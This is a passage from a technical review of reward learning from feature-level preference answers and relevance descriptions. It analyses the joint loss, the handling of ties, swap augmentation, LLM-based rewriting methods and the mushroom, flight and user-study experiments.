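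At $\beta = 0.5$, the feature answer only just offsets the wrong push on "light". With a $\beta$ below about 0.486, the first step would still raise the score. After the joint step, though, the model gives A a 75% chance of beating B, so the whole-output choice leaves less error to correct and its push falls to 0.254. The push from the heaviness answer is still 0.444, so the joint push on "light" goes from −0.012 to −0.095. A smaller $\beta$ would only delay this correction.

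### What the final weights can undo

Fixing both weights at 1 kept the example simple, but it gives the feature answers too much influence over trade-offs. Suppose someone picks green over red nine times in ten, and heavy over light six times in ten. The feature loss alone would then fit a gap of 2.20 for colour and 0.41 for heaviness. With both weights at 1, the model would treat colour as more than five times as important, when the person may find heaviness harder to judge. The final weights are meant to correct this. If whole-output choices show that the person trades the two features evenly, training can give heaviness a weight 5.4 times as large as colour's.

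Once the weights are free, however, they can also reverse the feature answers, because the formula allows them to be negative. Suppose training has fitted the feature answers well, so that green scores 2 points more than red, and heavy 2 points more than light. Every whole-output choice in the data favours a green, light mushroom over a red, heavy one. The table keeps the weight on colour at 1 and varies the weight on heaviness.

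| θ for heaviness | Feature loss | Whole-output loss | Predicted chance of picking green heavy over red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.313 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 88% |
| −0.5 | 0.254 | 0.049 | 73% |
| −1.5 | 0.254 | 0.007 | 27% |

The bottom row has the lowest joint loss, and its model predicts that a person who prefers green to red and heavy to light will usually take a red light mushroom over a green heavy one. The feature loss is the same in every row because it doesn't contain $\theta$.

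Whether training would end up there depends partly on the starting weights. With the feature scores held fixed, each choice of green light over red heavy raises the weight on colour and lowers the weight on heaviness by the same amount. The prediction for green heavy against red light depends on the sum of the two weights, so these choices don't change it. Developers often start a layer from small random numbers, about half of them negative.

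One simple fix is to restrict the weights to positive values, for instance by training their logarithms, so that a mushroom that is better on every feature always gets the higher reward. Another is to collect whole-output comparisons that break the pattern, such as a heavy green mushroom against a light red one. Peng and colleagues drew their simulated pairs at random, which would produce many such comparisons, but they describe no restriction on the weights.

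Restricting the signs of the weights would be wrong for per-dimension comparisons. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) train a similar network on pairs of chatbot answers, with labels for which answer is more helpful, coherent, verbose and so on across ten qualities. Knowing which answer is more verbose doesn't tell a developer whether people like verbosity, so the model has to learn the sign of that weight from the overall choices, whereas in a feature-value comparison the person has already given the sign.

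Laguna and colleagues also found that learning the individual qualities better doesn't necessarily improve overall predictions. They compared several methods for choosing which quality labels to collect from a language model. The best method improved accuracy on the qualities fastest, but accuracy on overall preferences was about the same with every method.

An experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that adding a feature loss can leave a model relying on the wrong feature. For their cube-picking tasks, they replaced the list of features in the joint loss with a numerical encoding of the stated reason, "the cube is larger". One error term trained the overall reward, and another trained a separate score for how well a movement matched the reason. The table shows accuracy on the picking task after they swapped the cubes' colours. The middle column shows the adapted joint loss, and the last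 shows one of their own methods, which splits the reward into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder. This method fits the choices with the first part alone and penalises any difference between the two movements' remainders. A further term keeps the first part from accounting for the whole reward.

| Training data | Whole-output choices only | Adapted joint loss | Split reward |
|---|---|---|---|
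| Two tasks, numerical input | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| Two tasks, camera images | 17% | 29% | 71% |
| Four tasks, camera images | 53% | 81% | 96% |

The adapted loss helped a good deal in the last row but little in the others. It trains the model to recognise size, but the overall reward can still use colour. This tests the original method only indirectly, because Peng and colleagues' version has an explicit predictor for every feature, and a person could also have answered a question about colour.

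### How much weight β = 0.5 gives the features

Peng and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ and report that 0.5 "consistently achieved the best performance", but they don't give results for the others. Laguna and colleagues also use equal weighting by default. Even with equal weights, feature answers and whole-output choices can still contribute unequally to the loss.

The feature loss is a sum over $n$ features, while the whole-output loss has only one term per pair. Before training, when all the scores are zero, every answer has an error of 0.693. With six features and $\beta = 0.5$, the feature answers then make up six sevenths of the joint loss, or 86%. The shares would be equal at $\beta = 1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.14 for six features. Anyone who copies the setting into software that averages the feature errors instead of adding them would need to raise $\beta$ to 0.86 to keep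 the original balance with six features.

The share of the loss overstates the imbalance, though, because each feature answer affects only its own feature's scores, while a whole-output choice affects every feature's scores. If all the weights are 1, $\beta = 0.5$ and training has just begun, the whole-output choice and the colour answer affect the colour scores equally strongly, however many other features there are.

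The feature answers gain influence later, by an amount that depends on the pair. Suppose all six features favour A by 0.5. The overall gap is then 3, and the whole-output choice pushes on each score with a force of 0.047, compared with 0.378 from each feature answer. If three features favour A and three favour B, each by 0.5, the overall gap is zero and the whole-output choice still pushes with a force of 0.5. Whole-output choices therefore keep most of their influence on pairs where the features conflict, which are the pairs that reveal trade-offs.

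$\beta$ affects the final weights less directly. Only whole-output choices train them, so a higher $\beta$ slows their learning without adding competing evidence. The best value may well depend on the number of features, how reliably people answer each kind of question and how long training lasts. A sweep on tasks with six and eight features is therefore weak evidence for using 0.5 on other tasks.

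### Features the person does not care about

A person who cares only about colour has no true answer to "Do you prefer light or heavy?" The conference paper allows ties between whole mushrooms but not between feature values, and the workshop version allows no ties. The loss has a term for preferring A and a term for preferring B but none for a tie, so even ties between whole mushrooms have no effect on it. The simulated users in the experiments return 1 if they prefer A and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a preference for B.

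A tie does no harm when both options have the same feature value. If both mushrooms are green, the colour predictor gives them the same score, the error is 0.693 whatever the answer, and no score changes. With three equally likely values per feature, this happens in a third of feature questions. Ties cause problems when the values differ and the person doesn't care which one they get.

Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix gives a rule for labelling these cases. Hwang and colleagues describe the method as asking people to compare only the relevant features, in which case the irrelevant ones would have no labels. But their formula sums over all $n$ features, and in a footnote they mention learning from a full set of feature labels. The rule could make a large difference, because when only one of six features matters, five of the six feature questions about each pair concern things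 the person is indifferent to.

If the simulation applied its "−1 otherwise" rule to features, an irrelevant feature would always count in favour of mushroom B. Because B is a random mushroom, the answers would favour each feature equally often on average. Over many pairs, they would balance out and correctly bring the two features' scores together. But with only three pairs comparing the same two smells, all three answers would favour the same smell a quarter of the time, and the model would learn a preference that doesn't exist. Leaving out irrelevant features avoids this noise, but also removes the evidence that the person is indifferent to them. Those features' scores would then depend only on the whole-output choices, with the ambiguity that the feature questions were meant to resolve.

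Statisticians have better ways of handling ties. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a simple one, which is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss. This breaks the statistical assumptions behind the model but can work well when the aim is only to estimate strengths. In the feature loss, it would give an error of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

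where $d$ is the gap between the two values' scores. The error is smallest at $d = 0$, so one honest "I don't mind" would pull the scores together without any coin toss.

A model published by Roger Davidson in 1970 treats the tie as a third possible answer. In terms of scores, the probability of preferring value $p$ to value $q$ becomes

$$P(p \succ q) = \frac{e^{R(p)}}{e^{R(p)} + e^{R(q)} + \nu\, e^{(R(p)+R(q))/2}},$$

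and the last term in the denominator, divided by the whole denominator, is the probability of a tie. The number $\nu$ sets how readily people declare one. With $\nu = 1$, a tie has a 33% chance when the scores are equal, 24% when they differ by 2 and 12% when they differ by 4. If the person does express a preference, the probabilities are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes Davidson's model and an older one by Rao and Kupper, in which the preferred item has to be ahead by a margin. Both become the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when the tie parameter is set to rule out ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) concludes that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences. Either Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's could replace the logistic function in the feature loss without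 changing the rest of the method.

People also hesitate for reasons other than indifference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where nothing a person cares about favours either option, from conflict, where strong considerations favour each. Its example of conflict is choosing whether a runaway trolley kills the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. In simulations where each consideration concerned one feature, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when they didn't specify whether it was indifference or conflict.

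Answering "I don't mind" to a feature-value question more naturally suggests indifference, since the question is about only one feature. The same answer about whole outputs might mean that none of the features matter to the person, or that two important features favor different outputs. It would be reasonable to treat both cases as a small gap in reward, but only the second case suggests that the individual features have large weights.

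### Preferences that do not add up

Peng and colleagues leave it to later work to fully analyse preferences that don't break down by feature. The joint loss shows what would go wrong for the person in their football example, who has no view on bounciness, colour or size.

Suppose this person always picks the football and answers the three feature questions at random. If the weights are fixed at 1, the whole-output choices push the football's feature values up, while the random answers pull each pair of values together. At $\beta = 0.5$, these effects balance when each of the football's values is 0.59 higher than the basketball's. The model then gives the football an 86% chance of winning, although the person picks it every time. It also gives a basketball in the football's colour a 64% chance of beating an ordinary basketball, although the person doesn't care about colour.

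Free weights would fix only the first of these errors. The feature scores could shrink almost to zero to match the random answers, while the final weights grew until the football nearly always won. In the model, the choice would still depend on bounciness, colour and size, and the model would make bad predictions about balls that combine these features in new ways.

The problem here comes from the developer's list, which left out the feature that mattered, not from the additive formula. If the list had included the kind of ball, the person could have said that they prefer "football" to "basketball" on that feature and don't mind about the rest, and an additive reward would have represented their preferences exactly.

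A similar gap appears in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), which tried to score text with a weighted sum of 18 measurable features. The researchers fitted the weights to 182 comparisons by a language-model judge. On eight new prompts, the judge preferred the highest-scoring text to the lowest-scoring one only 62.5% of the time, a result compatible with chance given so few prompts. The judge's stated reasons included fluency and factual correctness, which none of the 18 features measured. Asking for preferences about each of the 18 features would not have captured these qualities.

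Interactions are a deeper problem because adding more separate features doesn't remove them. For example, a diner might want red wine with steak and white wine with fish. No additive reward can fit both choices, for the same reason that none could fit the cook whose preferences changed with the smell. If the data contain equal numbers of steak and fish dinners, the loss is lowest when red and white have the same score. The model then gives each wine a 50% chance of being chosen at every meal, as it would for a diner who didn't care about wine. A feature-value question doesn't help either, since the diner can't answer "red or white?" without knowing the meal.

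Language data may contain many preferences of this kind. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.017 between an answer's sentiment and whether people chose it, and of −0.007 for politeness markers. An additive reward would give both features little weight. Yet the paper also reports that such features can improve predictions when a model combines them with the text, and attributes this to interactions that depend on context. The low correlations fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the features might also have helped by measuring something the text model missed.

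One fix is to score the wine and the dish together, using the kind of grouped term that Braziunas and Boutilier use, but the number of combinations to ask about grows quickly. Another is to let the weights change with the situation. In the network of Laguna and colleagues, the prompt determines the weight on each quality, so the reward is additive for any one prompt but not across prompts. If the dish were part of the prompt, such a network could give red wine a positive weight for steak and a negative one for fish. Robotics researchers have also worked on features whose importance varies with context.

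Neither repair helps when a preference concerns more than one output at a time. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants an automated rule to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. This person's preference in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others, so no score for a single decision can express it, however many features the score includes. Flanigan and Si prove that for the most extreme preferences of this type, comparisons within individual cases can't even reveal that the preference exists.

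## Using what people leave unsaid to create more training pairs

The joint loss needs a separate answer about every feature. Peng and colleagues also ask one open question about each pair, about which features were important for the person's choice. The answer is a relevance description, such as "colour and smell". They treat every feature the person leaves out as irrelevant and use this to make new training pairs without asking more questions. They don't ask people to list the irrelevant features because the list could be long and they consider the question redundant.

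### Swapping the unmentioned features

The method, swap augmentation, takes each answered pair in turn:

1. Mark a feature as relevant if the description mentions it, and as irrelevant otherwise.
2. List every combination of irrelevant features: each one alone, each two together, and so on.
3. For each combination, copy both outputs and exchange the values of those features between the copies.
4. Give the new pair the original label and add it to the training data.

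In Peng and colleagues' example, output $a_1$ is (0, 1) and output $a_2$ is (10, 2). The first number might be a mushroom's poison content. The person prefers $a_1$ and mentions only the first feature, so the algorithm swaps the second values to get (0, 2) and (10, 1). It then records that the person prefers (0, 2).

If the mushrooms had a third feature that the person also left out, with values 7 and 4, one answer would produce three new pairs:

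| Features swapped | Preferred output | Other output |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original pair) | (0, 1, 7) | (10, 2, 4) |
| Second | (0, 2, 7) | (10, 1, 4) |
| Third | (0, 1, 4) | (10, 2, 7) |
| Second and third | (0, 2, 4) | (10, 1, 7) |

The algorithm either swaps a feature or leaves it alone, so if the outputs differ on $k$ unmentioned features, there are $2^k$ combinations. One of these swaps nothing, which leaves up to $2^k - 1$ new pairs. In the mushroom task, naming one of the six features gives at most 31 new pairs per choice, and about 12 on average because some features will match, while naming all six gives none.

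The new pairs cancel the credit that a whole-output choice gives to irrelevant features. Suppose the reward model currently puts $a_1$ ahead by 1.0 because of the first feature and by 0.8 because of the second. The original pair has a gap of 1.8, and training on it pushes each contribution up by 0.142. The swapped pair has a gap of 0.2, so training on it pushes the first contribution up by 0.450 and the second down by the same amount. Together, the pairs push the first up by 0.592 and the second down by 0.308. The second contribution keeps shrinking until it reaches zero, where the two pushes on it cancel.

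Swapping also solves part of the problem with ties. If only colour matters and both mushrooms are green, the label is arbitrary. Swapping all the other features turns A into B and B into A but keeps the label, so the original and swapped pairs contradict each other and the label has no net effect.

### Irrelevant here, or irrelevant everywhere

When a person doesn't mention weight, it may never matter to them, or the difference between these two weights may just not have mattered to this choice. Peng and colleagues describe a version of the algorithm for each reading. Under the first, the irrelevant features can take any values in the new pairs, so with five unmentioned features of three values each, a single choice would produce 59,049 labelled pairs. Under the second, the algorithm only exchanges values already present in the pair, which produces at most 32 pairs, counting the original.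 They use the second reading because it is more cautious, and leave a comparison of the two to later work.

The caution matters most when the outputs are nearly equal on a feature. Someone choosing between a $200 flight and a $205 flight may not mention price. Swapping the prices reverses a $5 difference, which is unlikely to change the choice. Under the general reading, the algorithm could also price the preferred flight at $900 and the other at $200, and still keep the label.

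Even the narrower reading can affect how a reward model scores other prices. If price has a single weight, a swap between $200 and $205 pulls that weight towards zero for every fare. The effect is small, though, because the pull grows with the square of the price difference when differences are small, so a $5 difference pulls about 400 times less than a $100 difference.

### Why silence can be informative

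The inference rests on pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out more than a speaker's words literally mean. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the mushroom task, gives the example "I ate some of the cookies." This is literally true even if the speaker ate them all, but listeners conclude that some are left because a speaker who had eaten them all could have said so.

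The Rational Speech Acts framework turns this reasoning into probabilities. Suppose that, beforehand, it is equally likely that some cookies are left and that none are. A listener who takes words literally would give each possibility a 50% chance after hearing that the speaker ate "some", but would be certain that none are left after hearing "all". In the framework's simplest version, a speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability this listener would give the truth after hearing it. A speaker who ate every cookie therefore says "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three, while a speaker who left some always says "some". By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears "some" should be 75% sure that cookies are left.

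The same reasoning applies to a forager who mentions only colour. Let $p$ be the probability, before the forager speaks, that weight matters, and let $h$ be the probability that the forager leaves weight out even though it matters. If people never mention irrelevant features, then

$$P(\text{irrelevant} \mid \text{unmentioned}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p\,h}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is 100% if people never leave out a relevant feature, 83% if they leave it out one time in five, and 67% if they do so half the time. At $h = 1$ it is 50%, so an omission gives no information. Swap augmentation treats $h$ as zero.

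An earlier experiment used a weaker inference from silence. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had people send messages to a computer program to teach it which coloured shapes to collect. After each message, one version of the program lowered its estimates for every feature the message didn't mention, so repeated silence gradually counted against a feature. This version earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for one that took messages literally and 44.3% for human learners. But it also read neutral phrases such as "pink circles" as praise, so the inference from silence may explain only part of the gain.

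### When people leave out something that matters

What people mention depends on what they think the listener needs. In the 2022 study, Sumers and colleagues had 99 people advise tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches. People mostly said which mushroom to pick when the tourist would visit one patch, and mostly described what a feature was worth when there were more. In the researchers' model, a guide who expects the tourist to make several more choices may mention a feature that doesn't matter at the first patch, but a guide thinking only of that patch will leave it out.

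A program that inferred how far ahead each person was thinking achieved an average future reward of 0.94. Two programs that assumed a fixed number of patches achieved 0.83 and 0.91, and one that took the messages literally achieved 0.79. But the gains came mainly from instructions to tourists about what to pick, not from descriptions of features. This may be because each description could cover only one feature, so little could be inferred from its leaving out the others.

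Peng and colleagues ask people about a single choice, which encourages them to think only of the pair in front of them. As in the driving study's model, people will then seldom name a feature on which the two outputs hardly differ, so $h$ is close to 1 for such a feature.

Several omitted features can also together outweigh the one a person mentions, even if each matters less on its own. Suppose the mentioned feature favours the chosen mushroom by 0.5 points, and four omitted features favour it by 0.4 each. Swapping one or two of the four leaves the chosen mushroom ahead, but swapping three puts it 0.3 points behind, and swapping all four puts it 1.1 behind. Five of the 15 new pairs therefore have the wrong label.

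*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried et al., 2022) gives an example in which someone picks an expensive JetBlue flight over cheaper ones and asks for "the JetBlue flight". This person may still prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal. Suppose flying JetBlue is worth 2 points to them and a low fare is worth 1. Swapping the fares creates a second pair, with a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive one from another airline, and the person would prefer the JetBlue flight again. Both labels are correct, but together the pairs pull the reward model's price preference towards zero. Other comparisons, such as between two JetBlue flights with different fares, have to restore it.

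Lin and colleagues' model keeps some uncertainty about features people don't mention, rather than treating silence as proof. It assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe their general preferences. The researchers collected 2,568 messages in a game that rewarded people for helping an assistant learn their preferences. Many were still incomplete, such as "one stop that is short", which leaves out price, arrival time and airline.

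Peng and colleagues used messages from this dataset in their flight experiment and had GPT-4 mark which of eight features each message made relevant. Four of the features are separate indicators for the airlines. If the algorithm swaps these one at a time, some new flights will belong to two airlines and others to none. For the message above and two flights from different airlines, this would affect eight of the 15 new pairs. An additive reward model could still use these pairs, since it scores each indicator separately, but a model that learns interactions between features would be training on impossible flights.

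### How one omission multiplies

The errors are larger when someone forgets to mention a feature that decided the choice. Suppose a pleasant smell is worth 2 points to a forager, green is worth 1, and nothing else matters. The forager picks a pleasant green mushroom over a stinking red one and hurriedly explains, "It's green." If the mushrooms differ on all six features, the algorithm makes 31 new pairs. It swaps the smells in 16 of them, and in all 16 it wrongly records that the forager prefers a stinking green mushroom to a pleasant red one.

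In general, leaving out one decisive feature can make $2^{k-1}$ labels wrong. The remaining pairs don't outweigh them, because the pleasant smell belongs to the preferred mushroom in half of the 32 pairs and to the rejected one in the other half. Together, the pairs train the reward model to give smell no value. If the forager later makes a choice that shows their true preference and mentions every feature, that choice adds only one pair.

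The algorithm adds every new pair at full weight, so the shortest descriptions, which may also be the most careless, have the most influence. Dividing each group's weight by its size would give every answer equal influence but would not correct the wrong labels.

A softer penalty could limit the damage further. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, trained reward models for a robot arm on demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model judged which parts of the robot's surroundings each instruction made relevant. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss:

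$$\lambda \sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|.$$

Here $s$ describes the current situation, $s^{(j)}$ is the same situation with random noise added to part $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if that part is relevant and 0 if not. The penalty grows when a supposedly irrelevant part changes the reward, but the reward model can still learn to use that part if the demonstrations show that it matters. The researchers also tried deleting the irrelevant parts from the input. Deletion worked well with perfect relevance judgements but poorly with the language model's, whereas the penalty was reliable with both.

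The language model found every relevant part when instructions were clear. With ambiguous instructions, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant parts. These misses are equivalent to wrong omissions in swap augmentation. When a further step used the demonstrations to clarify the instructions, the model marked fewer irrelevant parts as relevant but missed slightly more of the relevant parts (12%).

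### Rewriting text instead of swapping features

Swapping requires outputs made of separate, interchangeable features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in text and give toxicity as an example. Two answers may differ in toxicity, but neither contains a toxicity value that a program can copy into the other. Making an insulting answer less toxic means rewriting sentences, which may also change its length, tone and content. Their flight task uses written descriptions of preferences, but the flights are still lists of features.

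Later researchers have used language models to do the rewriting. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides the remedies into those that weaken the influence of irrelevant features and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. Swap augmentation belongs to the first group, while Crome, a method presented in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), belongs mainly to the second.

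In Crome, a language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse on one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. Crome pairs each rewrite with the original and labels the better of the two as preferred. Swap augmentation, by contrast, changes features that don't matter and keeps the existing label. Because Crome doesn't use anyone's description of their own preferences, it teaches general standards of quality rather than what a particular person cares about.

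Rewriting for clarity may also make an answer longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length. To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues take pairs of answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer helps with the new question, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward. The tie error is the half-win, half-loss formula from the previous section, although the printed version has the wrong sign.

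The researchers keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. This concentrates training on informative examples, but it could also favour failed rewrites, because a good reward model will appear wrong when the label is incorrect. The separate verification step therefore has to catch those rewrites.

They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers for Crome, then tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The table shows accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B language model. RRM, an earlier method, adds comparisons involving answers to other questions.

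| Training data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety questions, and Crome does slightly worse on both kinds of chat. Another version of Crome, which compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one, beat RRM by a wider margin, 87.8% to 82.5%. On a benchmark that changes the wording of answers but not their meaning, that version did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

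The researchers also tried other ways of making ties. The one closest to swap augmentation rewrites the rejected answer so that it matches the preferred one in substance but keeps its own style. This method scored best on the rewording benchmark, while the unrelated questions scored best on RewardBench. Every version with ties did better on average than one without them, which supports the idea that examples of what doesn't matter are useful. The unrelated questions are also more practical because they need no further rewriting.

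### When a rewrite changes too much

*RATE* (2024) shows that a language model asked to change only the sentiment of a text also alters things like grammar and tone. If it changed only the sentiment, changing the sentiment back would restore the original distribution of rewards, but it doesn't. To measure the effect of one feature more fairly, *RATE* compares a text rewritten once with the same text rewritten twice, so that both carry traces of the rewriting.

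Such traces could mislead a reward model during training if they appear only in the winning answers or only in the losing ones. In Crome, rewritten answers win some pairs and lose others, which gives some protection. In the more recent *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they always lose. The researchers first identify superficial traits that a reward model favours, such as padding or a confident tone. GPT-4o then adds one of these traits to the rejected answer, and the researchers train the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. The reward model might learn to penalise the trait, signs of GPT-4o's editing, or both.

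A filter removes rewrites that fail to add the trait or that make the rejected answer as good as the preferred one. It can still let through rewrites that make the answer worse. In one of the paper's illustrations, GPT-4o's edit is meant to change only how credible the answer seems, but it adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction about a model's accuracy, a figure that nothing in the question supports.

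He and colleagues compared their method with training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on a test of whether superficial tricks mislead reward models.

| Reward model | Before | With ordinary data | With rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data accounts for more than half of the improvement in every row. Rewriting added more on a second test of bias, with gains over ordinary data of 5.3 points for FsfairX, 4.4 for RM-Mistral and 0.3 for Skywork. General accuracy changed little. FsfairX gained 1.7 points overall, while the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4.

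*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights of the original pairs instead of labelling altered answers. It uses fixed rules to remove surface features such as formatting from the preferred answer, then measures how much that answer's lead over the rejected one changes. If the lead depends heavily on those features, it reduces the pair's weight. A change of 0.4 lowers the weight from 1 to 0.6, with an extra reduction if the preferred answer falls behind, and the weight never drops below 0.1. A bad edit can make the reward model learn too little from a real choice, but it can't add a false choice to the training data.

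This raised accuracy on the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. The smaller model's overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% when Liu and colleagues kept updating the weights during training, but fell to 66.4% when they calculated the weights only once, before training.

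## What the mushroom and flight experiments showed

Peng and colleagues tested the joint loss and swap augmentation on simulated foragers, on flight preferences that people described in their own words, and on 36 people who answered questions about mushrooms. In all three experiments, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer pairs than training on whole-output choices alone. But each pair came with more questions, so needing fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean less effort.

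### Simulated foragers

Each mushroom had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each, giving 729 possible mushrooms. Each simulated forager followed a reward function with one weight per feature, drawn from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Peng and colleagues made six reward functions. Two depended on a single feature, two on three features and two on all six.

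The foragers judged random pairs of mushrooms and never made a mistake. In every condition they chose between the whole mushrooms, and in some they also answered a feature-value question about every feature, gave a relevance description, or did both. The table shows how many answers the foragers gave per pair in each condition, and the average number of different whole-output pairs the reward model could train on, including the copies added by swap augmentation.

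| Answers collected | Answers per pair | Training pairs, one relevant feature | Training pairs, three relevant features | Training pairs, six relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice and feature-value answers | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice and description | 2 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 1 |

Peng and colleagues trained each reward model with five random seeds and measured the probability it gave to the truly best mushroom. Models trained on all three kinds of answer learned fastest for every kind of reward, and models trained on choices alone learned slowest. The advantage was largest when the reward depended on few features. They plot these results as learning curves and give no numbers for the gains in the text.

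Feature-value answers and descriptions each helped most when there were few pairs. The feature-value answers helped less as pairs were added because they began to repeat. With three values per feature, there are only 18 different feature-value questions, and ten random pairs cover about 92% of them. After that, a forager who makes no mistakes mostly gives the same answers again.

Leaving out either the feature-value answers or the descriptions made the results only slightly worse. The two therefore seem to provide much of the same information, although a description requires one open question and the feature-value answers require six.

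### Why sparse rewards favour the full method

The number of training pairs explains much of the trend. The fewer features a forager names, the more copies swapping can add.

When all six features matter, there is nothing to swap, so adding descriptions should make no difference. Yet Peng and colleagues report that descriptions contributed "meaningfully" for all three kinds of reward. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, as could the way the researchers drew the weights, if a supposedly relevant feature could still receive a weight of zero.

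Ties may also have widened the gap. The simulation gives every tie an arbitrary label by counting it as a preference for B. A third of random pairs tie when one feature matters, compared with about a tenth (assuming evenly spaced values) when all six matter. The choices-only model therefore had the most arbitrary labels in the condition where it did worst. Swapping cancels those labels when a single feature matters, so some of the gain may come from fixing a flaw in the simulation that an "about equal" option would also have fixed.

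The trend is also based on only two reward functions of each kind. The error bands show variation across the five seeds, not how much results would vary across other foragers.

### What the accuracy measure leaves out

Under an additive reward, the best possible mushroom has the best value on every feature. Finding it requires knowing that the forager prefers green to red and light to heavy, but not whether colour matters more than weight. Feature-value answers alone can therefore identify the best of the 729 mushrooms. Ranking a green heavy mushroom against a red light one also requires knowing the trade-off between colour and weight, which only whole-output choices reveal.

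Peng and colleagues don't say which mushrooms the best one was compared with. If it was compared with all the others, their measure mostly tests information that feature-value answers give directly. If it was compared with a small random set, trade-offs would matter more, because there might be no mushroom in the set that is best on everything.

The measure also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. Suppose only colour matters and the model scores the three colours −1, 0 and 1. The usual conversion, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, gives the best colour a probability of 67%. Scores of −3, 0 and 3 rank the colours the same way but give the best one 95%.

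Training on error-free answers keeps pushing scores apart, and the loss is summed over pairs. A model trained on 13 times as many pairs could therefore become confident sooner without ranking mushrooms any better. Measuring accuracy on new pairs would have distinguished higher confidence from better ranking. Measuring regret, the reward lost by following the model's top choice, would have done the same, and Basu and colleagues reported it for their simulated cars.

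### Real descriptions of flights

The simulated foragers named the relevant features perfectly. To test real descriptions, Peng and colleagues used the messages from Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game. Each flight had eight features: arrival time before a meeting, longest stop, number of stops, price and four airline indicators. Each feature's weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

The researchers sampled 20 reward functions with their messages and had GPT-4 mark which features each message made relevant. The game offered three flights at a time, and the researchers turned each set into two comparisons. They again trained each model with five seeds.

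The full method learned faster than training on choices alone. This is encouraging because the messages left out many of the features that mattered to travellers. If the five possible weights for each feature were equally likely, an average of 6.4 of the eight features would matter to each traveller. One message, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", mentions only two. For an average traveller, at least four of the other six would also matter, but swap augmentation treats all six as irrelevant.

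But the result doesn't show that such descriptions help by themselves. In the text, Peng and colleagues compare choices alone only with the full method, which also includes feature-value answers. The original game didn't ask for these answers, so they presumably came from the known reward functions and contained no mistakes. They could therefore have made up for misleading descriptions. Comparing choices alone with choices plus descriptions would have shown whether the descriptions help by themselves.

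### Thirty-six people with a scoring rule

For the user study, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online through Prolific and split them into three groups of 12. The first group only chose between mushrooms. The second also answered the feature-value questions, and the third did both and described the relevant features. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of the six reward functions from the simulation.

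The researchers trained reward models on random samples of each group's responses. The group that gave all three kinds of answer again produced the most accurate models, especially for sparse rewards. No group gave choices and descriptions without the feature-value questions, although that combination had done nearly as well in simulation and would have been much shorter.

The researchers taught participants to read a reward function and calculate a mushroom's score, then had them answer according to the functions provided rather than their own tastes. Every question therefore had a correct answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy exactly. This also removed most of the difficulty of saying which features matter. Someone whose sheet shows that only smell counts can write "smell" without working out whether they care about weight, and is unlikely to forget a feature that matters.

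The study therefore shows that people can apply a scoring rule and report its parts accurately enough to train a reward model. The driving study was closer to real use because its passengers answered from their own preferences and then judged the resulting cars.

### Did the extra questions take more effort?

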